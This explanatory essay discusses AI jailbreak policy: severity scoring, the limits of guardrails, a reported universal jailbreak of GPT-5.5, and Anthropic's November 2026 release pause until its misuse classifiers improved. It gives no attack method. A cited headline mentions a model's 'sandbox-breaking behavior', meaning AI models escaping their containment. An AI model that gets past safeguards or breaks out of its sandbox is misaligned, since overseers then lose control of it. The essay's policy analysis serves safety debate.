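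A rule that any jailbreak disqualifies a model would keep almost every model off the market. Anthropic thinks perfect resistance is probably impossible, and Resilient Cyber describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. The US government didn't use export controls against that model, although a universal jailbreak is generally more serious than a narrow one. A difference in capability or a fast fix by OpenAI might justify the different treatment, but a rule based only on whether someone had found a jailbreak couldn't justify it.

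Treating jailbreak findings strictly can also harm security. Defenders lose access along with attackers, and companies may become less willing to let outsiders look for problems if one report can get a product shut down. After Fable 5 returned, Moussouris still argued against "trigger-happy guardrails" and for giving defenders broad access as fast as possible.

Tolerating a jailbreak also has problems, especially when the justification is that the same help is available elsewhere. Withdrawing one model may achieve little in that case, but if every developer reasons this way, the least protected model on the market lowers the standard for all the others. A jailbreak rated severe in June could be rated informational by December only because another company had released a capable model with weak safeguards. The measured severity of new jailbreaks would then fall even though the danger to the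 public had risen.

A severity score can also give false reassurance. Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. A Resilient Cyber essay argues that organisations relied too heavily on CVSS when deciding what to fix first, because the basic score ignores whether attackers are using a vulnerability and what they could reach through it. The US government has since stopped basing its repair deadlines on CVSS. The essay also warns that a scale run by the companies it applies to will lack credibility, and prefers a system from OWASP, a software security organisation. Its author helped found that project, so this preference isn't neutral, but the concern about credibility is reasonable.

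### The November pause

In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard" it thought more capable models required. The pause delayed some launches. Amodei (2026), who leads the company, announced it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as one of several voluntary steps. Johnson (2026) quotes the passage announcing the pause in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

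News coverage often conflated the release pause with a separate decision to delay training the next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026) explains in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the training delay was meant to improve security and alignment and was not a response to a particular incident. The release pause has no fixed length because it depends on the classifiers.

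The classifiers had not obviously become worse. Earlier that month, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, while Anthropic described its safeguards as equally robust. Filters that were acceptable for one model could still be too weak for a more capable successor, because a successful jailbreak can then do more harm.

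The pause is also evidence against relying on capability for robustness. If Anthropic had expected the new models to resist jailbreaks because they were more capable, it would have had less reason to wait for better filters. In this case, progress on defence limited how soon the public could use a more capable model.

The pause covered general release, so it did not necessarily prevent all use. Anthropic already had a way to offer selected users capabilities that it withheld from the public. Fable 5.2 passes blocked cybersecurity and biology requests to weaker models, while organisations that complete a verification programme can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards. Verification reduces the number of possible attackers, but it can't stop a criminal who steals an approved user's account.

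Amodei wants the law to require similar restraint from other companies. Ortutay reports that he proposed blocking the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. Such a rule would make robustness a condition of release before anyone reports a jailbreak, and would avoid a sudden withdrawal like the one in June. Someone would still have to decide how much robustness each level of capability requires. Anthropic decided this for itself in November, and a company with less caution or more commercial pressure could set a lower standard.
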